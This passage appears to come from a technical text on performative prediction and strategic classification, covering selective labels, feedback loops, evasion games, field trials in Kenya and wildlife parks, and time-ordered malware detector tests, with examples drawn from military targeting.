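Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that users see never give them a reason to change the model. An analyst can check stability by refitting the model on current data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that optimality is much harder to certify, because it depends on how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce. An army that tested for optimality by trial would have to act on many inferior target lists.

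In the patrol example the stable forecast is also optimal. An example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, with invented military details, shows that stable and optimal forecasts can differ. Districts are of two equally common types. With a forecast of 50%, the chance of an attack is 70% in one type and 30% in the other, and each ten-point change in the forecast moves the real chance two points in the same direction. Forecasts of 75% and 25% are stable, because they lead to attack rates of exactly 75% and 25%, and their average squared error is 0.188. The optimal forecasts are 83% and 17%, which lead to attack rates of 77% and 23% and have an average squared error of 0.183. These forecasts are exaggerated, but their error is lower because they push the attack rates further from 50%, which makes the outcomes more predictable.

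The difference is small here because the reaction is weak. In general, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data. A strong reaction allows a much larger distance.

Perdomo (2025) shows that a forecaster who randomises can always match outcomes on average, but also gives an extreme example in which such forecasts are very inaccurate. Suppose soldiers treat a district according to its danger rating p, and the chance of violence is p + 0.01 when p is at most one half and p − 0.01 when it is higher. A forecaster who mixes ratings of 50% and just above 50% passes every test that compares forecasts with outcomes, as long as the test does not react to tiny differences in the rating. Yet the average squared error is 0.25, the worst that any rating could produce, while a rating of 0% or 100% would have an error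 of 0.01.

Accuracy alone is not enough to choose between those two ratings, even though violence occurs 1% of the time with the first and 99% with the second. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, call accuracy a potentially "paradoxical notion" when predictions determine interventions. Their loss function can reward favourable outcomes as well as correct forecasts. Someone then has to decide openly which outcomes are favourable, and high accuracy is no longer enough to show which model is better.

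### Records of only the cases that users acted on

The retraining theorem assumes that developers see the true answer for a fair sample of new cases. In practice they often see it only for cases that someone chose to act on. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains this selective labels problem using bail decisions, the example Lakkaraju and colleagues used in 2017. Court records can show whether a defendant reoffended before trial only if a judge released him.

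An army's records have the opposite gap, because the army investigates, arrests or attacks people on its list and learns little about anyone else. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds this to the theory by assuming that users see the true answer only if the model's score reaches a threshold τ. A naive developer would retrain on those cases alone. In the phone-records example, 16,000 of the 17,960 flagged people were members, so a rule that flags everybody would be 89% accurate on those records, even though only 2% of the population are members.

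Acting on the list also changes who is left. Suppose the army in the same example kills or detains everyone on its first list. The 982,040 people who remain include 4,000 members, all of whom the classifier missed. Some may never have owned a phone. The old threshold now flags nobody, so the army lowers it until the classifier catches half of the remaining members, at a false positive rate of 1%. The new list includes 2,000 members and about 9,780 non-members, so its precision is about 17%.

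This happened without any member changing his habits or the group recruiting anyone. The same lower threshold would have had a precision of about 61% on the original population, because the list would also have included the 16,000 easily recognised members. A commander who judges the second list by the precision of the first will expect nine in ten names to be correct, when only about one in six are.

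Better statistics can solve only part of this problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, states that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment determines whether doctors observe a recovery. It uses standard measures for patients whose outcome is certain and experts' guesses for the rest. Intelligence analysts could make similar guesses about people below the threshold, but they may overlook the same members that the classifier does, for the same reasons.

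Another method compares decision-makers who differ in strictness. A lenient judge's records include outcomes for defendants whom a stricter colleague would have jailed. But decisions may also depend on information that nobody recorded, such as something a judge noticed in court or a targeting officer heard from an informant. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that the data may then give only a range of possible answers. To get a single answer, it assumes that the recorded features account for the selection and that every kind of case has some chance of receiving a label. A fixed threshold violates the second assumption because no case below it can receive a label.

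The label may also depend on the action. If soldiers record every man they kill in a flagged house as a fighter, the measured precision is 100% regardless of how many of the men were fighters.

### Feedback from looking where one looked before

Selective records do more damage when people use them to decide where to look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. He chooses the area by drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Whenever he discovers a crime, he adds a ball of that area's colour. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the share of visits to B tends towards 100%.

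The officer finds slightly more crime per visit in B, so he goes there more often and then finds more because of the extra visits. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of his visits depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, and years of records won't show that the rates are equal. An officer who chose an area at random each day would soon find this out.

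Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because reports arrive from both areas whether or not the officer visits, but they do not remove it. According to Ensign and colleagues' formula, if reports make up half of the weight in the data, area A receives about 46% of visits, close to the 48% that would match its share of crime. If reports make up a tenth, it receives about 38%.

Lum and Isaac had already found such a loop in a 2016 simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, applied to drug crime in Oakland. The simulated police kept returning to the same neighbourhoods, and the predictions moved far from the estimated true rates of drug use. An army that sends drones to wherever it last found weapons risks the same error. In that case, tips from residents correspond to reported crime.

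The urn model assumes that crime rates stay fixed and that nobody hides. The people an army watches can also deliberately change what it sees.

### Evasion as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, was an early paper that treated classification as a game against an opponent. Spam filtering and detecting computer intrusions became typical applications. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues describe this early work as zero-sum, meaning that one side gains what the other loses. They object that a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits the student. Targeting involves both kinds of relation, since a fighter gains when an army misclassifies him but a civilian wants the army to classify him correctly.

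The order of play matters as well. Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 prediction games are Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds to it. The developer leads by choosing the classifier, and the people who provide the data follow. Hardt and colleagues use the same order. In their game, "Jury" publishes a classifier f, and "Contestant", who knows f, changes features x to

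Δ(x) = argmax_y [f(y) − c(x, y)].

Here y ranges over all the features that Contestant could adopt, c(x, y) is the cost of changing from x to y, and f(y) is 1 for the result he wants and −1 otherwise. Getting that result raises f by 2, so he moves only if the cost is less than 2. Jury wants f(Δ(x)) to match the truth about Contestant before he moved. The paper's opening example is a college that favours applicants whose parents own many books, which leads parents to buy books that nobody reads.

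Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that Jury's best classifier, a Stackelberg equilibrium, is exactly a performative optimum. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction relies on a smooth response to the model, while strategic models derive the response from what people want.

In an invented example, 2,000 members of a group have suspicion scores spread evenly from 60 to 100, and the army flags everyone who scores 70 or more. Of the 98,000 civilians in the area, 200 score at least 70 and another 975 have scores spread evenly between 55 and 70. Each member is willing to lower their score by up to 15 points to avoid being flagged, for instance by changing phones and staying away from meetings.

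| Situation | Members flagged | Recall | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 70, nobody moves | 1,500 | 75% | 200 | 88% |
| Threshold 70, members move | 750 | 37.5% | 200 | 79% |
| Threshold 55, members move | 1,500 | 75% | 1,175 | 56% |

Members who score between 70 and 85 can lower their scores below the threshold of 70, so recall halves. Lowering the threshold by 15 points, to 55, restores recall but also flags 975 civilians whose scores never changed.

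In the game of Hardt and colleagues, everyone responds, including people with nothing to hide. If the 975 civilians also lowered their scores by up to 15 points, they would escape, and precision would return to 88%. To do this, they would each need to know about the rule and give something up, perhaps a phone that they need for work.

The example is easy to solve because its costs are what Hardt and colleagues call separable, meaning that the cost of a change depends on the difference between a value for the starting point and a value for the end point. For such costs they give an efficient method with nearly the best possible accuracy. For general costs the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, so finding a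 performative optimum can be just as hard.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned a rough cost to changing each of 15 features. For example, a spammer loses revenue by removing a link but loses almost nothing by changing the number of words. They then simulated spammers whose true costs differed from the assumed ones. Their classifier did better than a standard one that ignores gaming, even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were quite inaccurate. Because the evasion was simulated, the spammers could change only what the researchers allowed them to change.

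### Gaming and real change

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) use a causal model to distinguish gaming from improvement. Let Y be the truth about a person and Ŷ the classifier's answer. Gaming changes Ŷ but not Y, whereas improvement changes both. For example, a member of an armed group may drop off a target list by leaving his phone at home or by leaving the group, but only leaving the group ends his membership. Miller, Milli and Hardt measure improvement as the average of Y after people respond to the classifier, minus the average before.

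People can improve only by changing features that cause Y. But Miller and colleagues show that a classifier built on signs of membership can still encourage real change rather than gaming, if changing a cause and its sign together is easier than changing the sign alone. Suppose a group punishes any member who misses his daily call. The only practical way to stop calling may be to leave the group, even though the calls do not make anyone a member.

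They also prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which. An army that hopes its target list will persuade fighters to give up relies on a causal claim about what makes them do so, whether or not it has examined that claim.

Real change can be welcome and still make a classifier less accurate. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, separate two effects. If the classifier uses only features that do not cause Y, evasion changes both the mix of features and the relationship between those features and Y. In the threshold example, about 43% of people with scores between 69 and 70 are members at first. If evading members change their scores only as much as they need to, 750 of them move into that range, and the share of members there rises to about 92%.

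If the classifier uses only causes of Y, and the unobserved causes are independent of them, people's responses to it produce only covariate shift. If a bank bases its lending on income, applicants' incomes may rise, but a given income still predicts repayment as before.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, turn this into two guarantees. They study a lender who can observe applicants' income, which affects repayment, and education, which in their example correlates with repayment only through unobserved social background. Applicants will spend up to a budget δ to be accepted. The first theorem assumes that background can change whether someone repays only within a limited range of incomes, and that every applicant in this range could raise his income above it within the budget. A classifier that uses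 only income then makes no errors once people have adapted, for any budget above a fixed level. It does this by setting the income threshold high enough that everyone who meets it will repay.

The second theorem drops the assumption of a limited range and applies to classifiers fitted before anyone adapts. Its measure of error is cross-entropy, a loss that grows without limit as a classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. This loss has an upper bound for the causal classifier but not for one that uses all features. In simulations with two features, Góis and colleagues tuned both kinds of classifier to one budget and tested them on a larger one. The causal classifier stayed optimal, while the other began to make errors.

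The bound can still be large because it includes the full uncertainty about the hidden factor. If that factor is as uncertain as a fair coin, the bound is at least one bit, and answering "50%" to every question never loses more than one bit. The classifier also loses the information that the other features would have added. Most evidence about membership consists of its effects, so an army that kept only the causes might have little evidence left.

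The first theorem assumes that applicants are willing to become good borrowers. A fighter who intends to keep fighting has no equivalent option, unless perhaps an amnesty makes it feasible to leave. Both theorems also have the same weakness as invariant prediction, because they require the relation between causes and outcome to stay fixed.

### Secrecy and chance

The obvious defence is to keep the rule secret. In the threshold example, if members wrongly believe the cut-off is 80, those who score between 80 and 95 drop to just below 80, those between 70 and 80 think they are already safe, and recall stays at 75%. If they believe it is 60, only members who score below 75 can get under it, and recall is 62.5%. In both cases recall is higher than the 37.5% the army gets when members know the rule.

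Secrecy also means that the army doesn't know what members believe the rule is. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls this position "Jury in the Dark". Nearly all methods for strategic classification assume that people respond to the true classifier, which can mislead the army. If it lowers the threshold to 55 while members still believe it is 80, it flags 975 more civilians to counter an evasion that isn't working. Civilians cannot adjust to a secret rule either, so a trader who does not know that swapping phones looks suspicious will keep doing it.

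Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a classifier from its decisions. They accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good performance. It probably becomes less valuable to an army with each strike that helps the targeted group infer the classifier.

Randomisation works even if the adversary knows the rule, as long as he cannot see the draw. Suppose the army tosses a coin to choose between thresholds of 70 and 55 after members have decided whether to move. Getting just below 70 now gives a member only an even chance of escape, so he will lower his score by at most 7.5 points to get there, instead of 15. Members who score between 70 and 77.5 therefore move to just below 70. Those between 60 and 62.5 move below 55 and are safe, and the others stay where they are. Members above 77.5 are always flagged,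 and those who end up between 55 and 70 are flagged half the time. Average recall is 75%, the same as with a fixed threshold of 55, but the average number of civilians flagged falls from 1,175 to about 688, and precision rises from 56% to about 69%.

Random selection helps because members must put effort into adapting before they know whether it will protect them. This benefit shrinks if the army repeats the draw every week and keeps the names. After four draws, a civilian who scores between 55 and 70 has a 94% chance of having been on a list at least once. Random selection is also easier to defend for some purposes than for others. Soldiers can search cars at random, but a commander could hardly justify using a coin toss to decide whether to put a man with a score of 60 on a list of people to attack.

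### Assumptions that fail in war

The threshold of 55 was right only because the army knew that members could change their scores by at most 15 points. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) doesn't assume that the developer knows how hard it is for people to change their data, so the developer cannot calculate the best classifier in advance and has to learn over many rounds. The paper measures success by Stackelberg regret, the gap between the developer's average loss and that of the best fixed classifier in hindsight, given how people would have responded to that classifier. Such methods require the developer to observe the loss in each round, but an army rarely finds out which members it missed.

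The best-response formula also describes a person who wants the best result for himself at the lowest cost. Miller and colleagues' main results require only that people come close to this, which allows for ordinary mistakes. An armed group can depart from it much further, because its leaders may order a costly change that does not benefit an individual fighter, or place discarded phones with civilians so that the army attacks the wrong people. In the case of the phones, a false positive is part of the adversary's aim, and f(y) − c(x, y) does not represent that aim.

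Armies and their adversaries also respond to each other repeatedly. Basic performative prediction, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, assumes that the environment has no memory, so the same model always produces the same data. But a group that has lost men to phone tracking does not return to its old habits when the army goes back to an earlier model. Researchers have extended the theory to environments with memory, and Horowitz and Rosenfeld list work that relaxes the assumptions about costs and the order of play. Each extension requires more knowledge of how the other side behaves.

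The consequence of a flag also affects how much people will change their behavior to avoid it. If members in the threshold example would lower their scores by up to 15 points to escape surveillance, they might lower them by up to 30 to escape an air strike. Everyone who scores below 85 could then get below the threshold of 55, and recall would fall to 37.5% again. A trial in which flags led only to surveillance would have measured only the 15-point shift.

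## Field experiments on acting on predictions

Theory can explain why people change their behaviour to influence a classifier, but not how much they will change it. Measuring this takes an experiment in which someone acts on the predictions. Civilian organisations can run better experiments than armies can, because an army cannot choose at random whom to attack. A college that wants to know whether a reminder works can send it to a randomly chosen half of its students and compare the two groups. Random selection prevents confounding. The college also sees what happens to the students who got no reminder, so it avoids the problem of selective labels.

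### Predicted risk and the effect of acting

Companies that sell subscriptions often predict which customers are about to leave, then make those customers an offer to stay. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) found that a retention programme aimed at the customers most likely to leave did considerably worse than one aimed at the customers on whom it had the largest estimated effect. An offer can also drive customers away. In a separate study by Ascarza, Raghuram Iyengar and Martin Schleicher, retention campaigns frequently had the opposite of their intended effect, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Retention Plans Don't Work*. One danger is that the offer reminds customers they have other options.

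*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) makes the same comparison with students, who must renew their applications for US federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural science organisation, ran two randomised trials with more than 53,000 community college students. The control group received the college's usual emails. The other students also received texts and emails telling them, for example, that many people finish the form within 30 minutes. These messages raised the share who filed by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in the first year and from 38% to 50% in the second.

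Athey and colleagues asked which students the college should remind if it could remind only half of them. They fitted one model to predict who would file without a reminder, and another, a causal forest, to estimate how much a reminder would help. The causal forest repeatedly divides students into groups by features such as age and grades, choosing divisions that make the reminder's effect differ as much as possible between groups. It then combines 3,000 such sets of divisions.

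Athey and colleagues could score any rule for choosing whom to remind without running a separate trial of it, because reminders in the 2017 data were assigned at random. About half of the students a rule would pick had received a reminder, and about half of those it would pass over had not. The outcomes of these students, suitably weighted, show what the rule would have achieved. The researchers scored each rule only on students whose data had not been used to fit it.

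Reminding a random half of the students would achieve half of the gain from reminding everyone. Reminding the half with the largest estimated effects would achieve about 68% of it. Reminding the half predicted least likely to file, who seemed to need help most, would achieve less than a third, so the college would have done better to choose students at random. Prioritizing the students predicted most likely to file worked well, but nobody could have known that before the trial.

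A reminder seems to help people who are already close to acting. If it multiplies everyone's odds of filing by 1.3, a student with a 5% chance rises to only 6.4%, one with a 50% chance to 56.5%, and one with a 95% chance to 96.1%. Athey and colleagues fitted a simple model in which the odds change by the same factor for everyone. Targeting based on this model put students with middling chances first and achieved about 75% of the full gain (95% confidence interval 67% to 84%). This was the best result, although the interval overlaps with the causal forest's (60% to 77%).

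The causal forest did less well partly because effects are harder to estimate than outcomes. The college can see whether a student filed, but not what the same student would have done in the other group. The forest's estimates exaggerated the differences between students. A calibration test gave slopes between 0.55 and 0.79, where 1 would mean the estimated differences were the right size.

In another setting the people at highest risk could gain the most, and Athey and colleagues expect the pattern to vary from case to case. Accurate predictions of risk do not reveal the pattern. A target list that ranks people by how certain it is that they belong to an armed group also ranks by prediction, and the members who are easiest to recognise need not be the ones whose loss would hurt the group most.

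### Paying people to change their data

The students had no reason to influence the models, because nobody had yet used them to choose among the students. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment in Kenya that gave people a reason to influence a model. Many lenders there decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to predictions made about them from their phone use.

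The trial enrolled 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded calls, texts, battery level and other data, but not the content of messages. In control weeks the app paid a flat sum, so that each person's normal behaviour could be measured. In other weeks people received an offer about a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The behaviour and the amount were both chosen at random, and some offers deducted money instead. At enrolment, staff discussed with participants how to change each type of behaviour, so that people would not need months to discover the easy ways.

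These offers measured the cost of changing each behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that moving a behaviour from its normal level x₀ to x costs a person ½c(x − x₀)². Someone who earns β for each extra unit then does best at

x = x₀ + β/c,

so the size of the response reveals c. According to their 2025 revision, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, c was about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. An extra cent per action would therefore add about 29 texts a week but only two calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones. Average battery level was among the best predictors of the characteristics the app tried to guess, and it was easy to manipulate. The estimated cost of changing how much time people spent near the study office was enormous, which probably means that small payments did not affect where they went.

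In the last stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were high earners, intelligent, or had some other trait. The researchers compared two kinds of rule, each using at most three features. The ordinary rule was the one that best fitted the data from control weeks. The manipulation-aware rule minimised the error expected after people had responded to it, which is the Stackelberg solution from strategic classification with measured costs. For income, the ordinary rule paid more for outgoing calls and incoming texts and less for outgoing texts. The manipulation-aware rule gave calls nearly the same weight, cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters, and did not use incoming texts as a separate feature.

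The experiment also randomized who was told the rule. Some people knew only the characteristic and the reward, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the root mean squared error in dollars, which is the typical difference between what people earned under a rule and what they should have earned given their true characteristics.

| Situation, averaged over all characteristics | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
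|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reason to change behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| People paid, rule secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| People paid, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Researchers' forecast for disclosed rules | 7.78 | 4.02 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. When disclosed, the manipulation-aware rule had an error 9.3% higher than that of the ordinary rule kept secret, and 11% higher than its own error in secret. Accounting for manipulation made it about 2% less accurate on unmanipulated data. Its advantage over the ordinary rule under disclosure was statistically significant when the researchers pooled all characteristics, but not for income alone. A 2023 version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported increases in error from disclosure of 17% for the ordinary rule and 6% for the manipulation-aware rule, so the direction of these effects is more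 certain than their size.

The forecast that the ordinary rule's error would double was far too pessimistic, because people manipulated their phones less, or less effectively, than the model of costs implied. The trial also tested weak rules, since phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so a strong classifier might lose more or less than 23% of its accuracy.

Secrecy worked well for a few weeks. Among people who did not know the rule, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction, and the ordinary rule lost little accuracy. A patient opponent can still work out a secret rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months working out a lender's rule by using 30 SIM cards to study its decisions, then stole $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

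Regular retraining was an unreliable alternative. In simulations based on the measured costs, an ordinary rule came close to the manipulation-aware one after about four rounds of retraining, then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually performed worse than it had before any retraining.

### Searching for poachers

Participants in Nairobi agreed to let researchers monitor their phones, whereas poachers hide their snares and can avoid places where they expect patrols. Predicting poaching is therefore the closest tested case to locating an adversary who moves.

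The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, or PAWS, divides a park into one-kilometre squares and predicts where rangers will find signs of poaching. It uses terrain, roads, villages, animal density and the amount of patrolling in the previous period. Its training data come from rangers' own records, so the labels are selective. A recorded snare is certain evidence of poaching, but a square without one may only have had a hurried visit. The developers therefore train several models, each without the negative records from squares where patrols covered less than a minimum distance. The minimum differs between models, and PAWS combines their predictions.

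*AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes two early tests of a model that predicts poaching in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Rangers first visited two areas that the model rated as hotspots, and later spent eight months visiting 27 areas that it rated high or low. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) consider the first test inconclusive because it had no control group. In the second test, only 9% of the areas were high-risk.

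Xu and colleagues ran larger tests in Murchison Falls National Park, also in Uganda, and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. In Murchison Falls they chose rarely patrolled blocks of two by two kilometres and sorted them into high, medium and low predicted risk. In Srepok they used blocks of three by three kilometres and discarded the half with the most past patrolling. They then chose five blocks from each of the top, middle and bottom fifths of predicted risk. The blocks were not a random sample, because the park manager wanted places near roads and inside a core zone. The rangers did not know each block's risk group.

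| Squares with signs of poaching, out of squares patrolled | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The predicted order held in all four periods, but the evidence from Srepok is stronger. In Murchison Falls, rangers covered about 5 kilometres in each high-risk square and between 2 and 2.5 in the others, and longer searches find more poaching. Adjusting for distance removes the difference between high and medium risk: for every 100 kilometres of patrol, rangers found poaching in about 9 high-risk squares, 10 medium-risk squares and 5 low-risk squares. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rangers already sensed which areas deserved more effort.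 In the first Srepok period, effort was similar in all three groups, and the corresponding figures were 13, 4 and 0.

Past records predicted which squares were riskier better than they predicted how often rangers would find poaching. In Srepok's earlier dry-season records, rangers had found poaching in about one entry in 400, where each entry covers one square for two months. In the tests, they found it in 7 of 65 medium-risk squares. They may have searched more carefully because of the test, or poaching may have increased. The park also had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016.

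Accuracy also varied from year to year. Xu and colleagues measured it by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In tests on Srepok's past data, one of their best models had an AUC of 0.85 for 2017 and 0.68 for 2018. They trained each model on only the three preceding years because older records predicted less well.

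Much less is known about whether patrols deter poachers or displace them. PAWS uses earlier patrols as a feature because they may deter poachers, but the field tests did not measure whether poachers stopped or went elsewhere. Finds in low-risk squares did not rise in the second period at either park, which is weak evidence that poachers did not quickly move there. Poachers could have moved outside the test area, and some snares may have been set before the test began. A proper test would assign patrols at random, then search both the patrolled squares and their neighbours.

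People can learn to evade enforcement by experiencing it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak of Chilean vendors who sold an endangered fish despite a ban. More enforcement could help the vendors learn how inspectors made decisions and evade inspection more effectively. Data from a single season of patrols might not show this kind of learning.

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* also reports that patrol plans that allow for uncertainty increase snare detection by 30% on average. Xu and colleagues calculated this figure by comparing the plans on the same uncertainty-adjusted objective that produced the new ones, so the figure does not show how many more snares rangers would find.

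### Applying the results to war

Participants in Nairobi could win at most about $10 a week, so the formula x₀ + β/c may not hold when people are trying to escape an air strike. The ranking of behaviors by how hard they are to change is probably a better guide than the measured size of the differences, since a fighter should also find it easier to send fewer texts than to move house. But participants responded less to deductions than to payments, and evasion usually means doing less of something.

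An army also cannot measure these costs by making random offers to its enemies, so it would have to ask experts. The researchers in Kenya tested roughly that by asking 171 people, including academics, research assistants and American online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The predicted costs had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones, but the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* shows that they could still be useful. In simulations with a disclosed rule for predicting income, the error was $3.88 for the ordinary rule, $3.64 for a rule based on the survey and $3.59 for a rule based on measured costs. The survey did not improve predictions of people's intelligence. Rough guesses about an adversary's costs may therefore be better than assuming that he will not react, though experts on an armed group would have no experiment to correct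 them.

None of these trials tested an opponent who wants the wrong person flagged. A participant in Nairobi gained nothing from making a neighbour look rich, and the poaching tests did not examine whether anyone laid false signs to draw rangers away. An armed group can make other people look like targets and can lay false signs, and the difficulty of changing one's own data is weak evidence about either tactic.

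The trials also moved slowly compared with war, where an armed group can change its habits with one order. Each Kenyan challenge lasted about six days, and people who had seen a disclosed rule for a characteristic never later received a secret rule for the same characteristic. In Srepok, a ranking of areas based on records that ended in April 2018 was still useful the following winter.

Mistakes in these experiments did little harm. Athey and colleagues found no sign that reminders stopped anyone from filing, and a patrol that finds no snares loses a day's work. The Srepok test was a success even though rangers found nothing in two thirds of the high-risk squares. The same proportion of errors on a list of people to attack would be a catastrophe. Because mistakes did little harm, the researchers could also send patrols into low-risk areas to check the model's negative predictions. An army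 could watch some of the people its classifier does not flag, but it could not attack them to learn the effect of strikes.

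## Computer tests of classifiers over time and under attack

The trials in Nairobi and in the wildlife parks lasted weeks or seasons, and the people in them had little reason to study the model closely. In computer tests, researchers can replay twelve years of records in order, or attack a classifier with full knowledge of how it works, without harming anyone. Much of the best evidence comes from malware, because its makers try to evade detectors and researchers have copies of millions of programs, each marked with a date.

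### Three kinds of test

In a random split, developers shuffle all their labelled cases, fit the classifier to one part and test it on the rest. In a time-ordered test, they fit it to cases from before a certain date and test it on later ones. In an adaptive test, an attacker may change the test cases after studying the defence.

An invented example shows how adversaries can lower a classifier's detection rate. Suppose malware comes in families of 100 nearly identical variants. A random split puts about 80 of each family in the training data and 20 in the test, so the classifier has trained on close copies of everything in the test and catches 99%. In a time-ordered test, the families are new, and it catches 90%. But the makers of those families were trying to evade older detectors. Suppose one of them can check drafts against the new detector, and each draft has a 10% chance of getting through.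 After 20 drafts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so a detector with 90% recall in the time-ordered test stops this person only 12% of the time.

*Trident* (2026) cites research that found malware developers often submit early versions to public services such as VirusTotal, which scans a file with many antivirus products, and revise the code until no product detects it.

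In the notation of performative prediction, an adaptive test estimates

max over a in A of Risk(θ, a(D)),

where A is the set of changes that the attacker can make to the cases. Doing nothing is always one of the options, so the error in an ideal adaptive test is at least as high as on unaltered cases. Time order carries no such guarantee, because next year's cases may happen to be easier. The adaptive figure also depends on A. If the testers overlook a kind of change, or search for the worst one badly, they will report too low an error.

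### Malware detectors over time

By 2018, some published Android malware detectors had F₁ scores of up to 0.99, which suggested that the problem was nearly solved. The F₁ score, 2PR/(P + R), combines precision P and recall R and is high only if both are high. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested two well-known detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. DREBIN examines an app's permissions and other contents, and MaMaDroid examines the calls between an app's functions.

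Kevin Allix and colleagues had already shown that a test overstates a malware detector's performance if the detector was trained on apps newer than those in the test. Pendlebury and colleagues added that harmless and malicious test apps must come from the same period, and that the test must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10%. They combined these requirements into a general method for time-ordered evaluation.

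| F₁ score | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Fitted to 2014, tested on 2015–16, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Fitted to 2014, tested on 2015–16, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last row shows how an unrealistic base rate can hide the decay. If 90% of the apps are malware, a rule that calls every app malware has a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F₁ score of 0.95, which is slightly higher than DREBIN's 0.94.

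In the realistic time-ordered test, MaMaDroid's precision averaged 0.77 and its recall 0.20, meaning it missed four fifths of the malware. Someone who checked only the flagged apps would have thought the classifier fairly reliable. When the harmless and malicious apps came from different periods, its F₁ score doubled to 0.65, probably because it could partly tell old apps from new ones, much as the X-ray model in the earlier example distinguished between two collections.

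Testing in time order can also change which detector looks best. On a random split, a deep-learning detector scored about the same as DREBIN. Over the two later years, the deep-learning detector did better, with an average F₁ score of 0.64, although DREBIN was ahead for the first few months.

Newer studies cover much longer periods. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and fitted malware detectors to the first two years. The best detector missed 1.7% of malware in held-out months of those two years, 51% in 2016–17 and 64% in 2018–2025. The results varied greatly from year to year, but the false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%.

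At those average rates, if 10% of apps were malware, precision would fall only from 80% to 75%, while recall would fall from 98% to 36%. Evasion also reduced recall much more than precision in the hypothetical phone-records example.

Adversaries do not cause all of this decay. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless apps moved further from their 2013 pattern than malware did. The likely causes are new versions of Android and new ways of writing software. The paper also compared three detectors, one using an app's contents, one its behaviour when run, and one the structure of its code. They agreed well on apps from 2014, but by 2024 they agreed less often than chance would predict. Combining all three kinds of evidence still helped in the later years. The best F₁ score for 2018–2025 rose from 0.36 with one kind to 0.48 with a combination.

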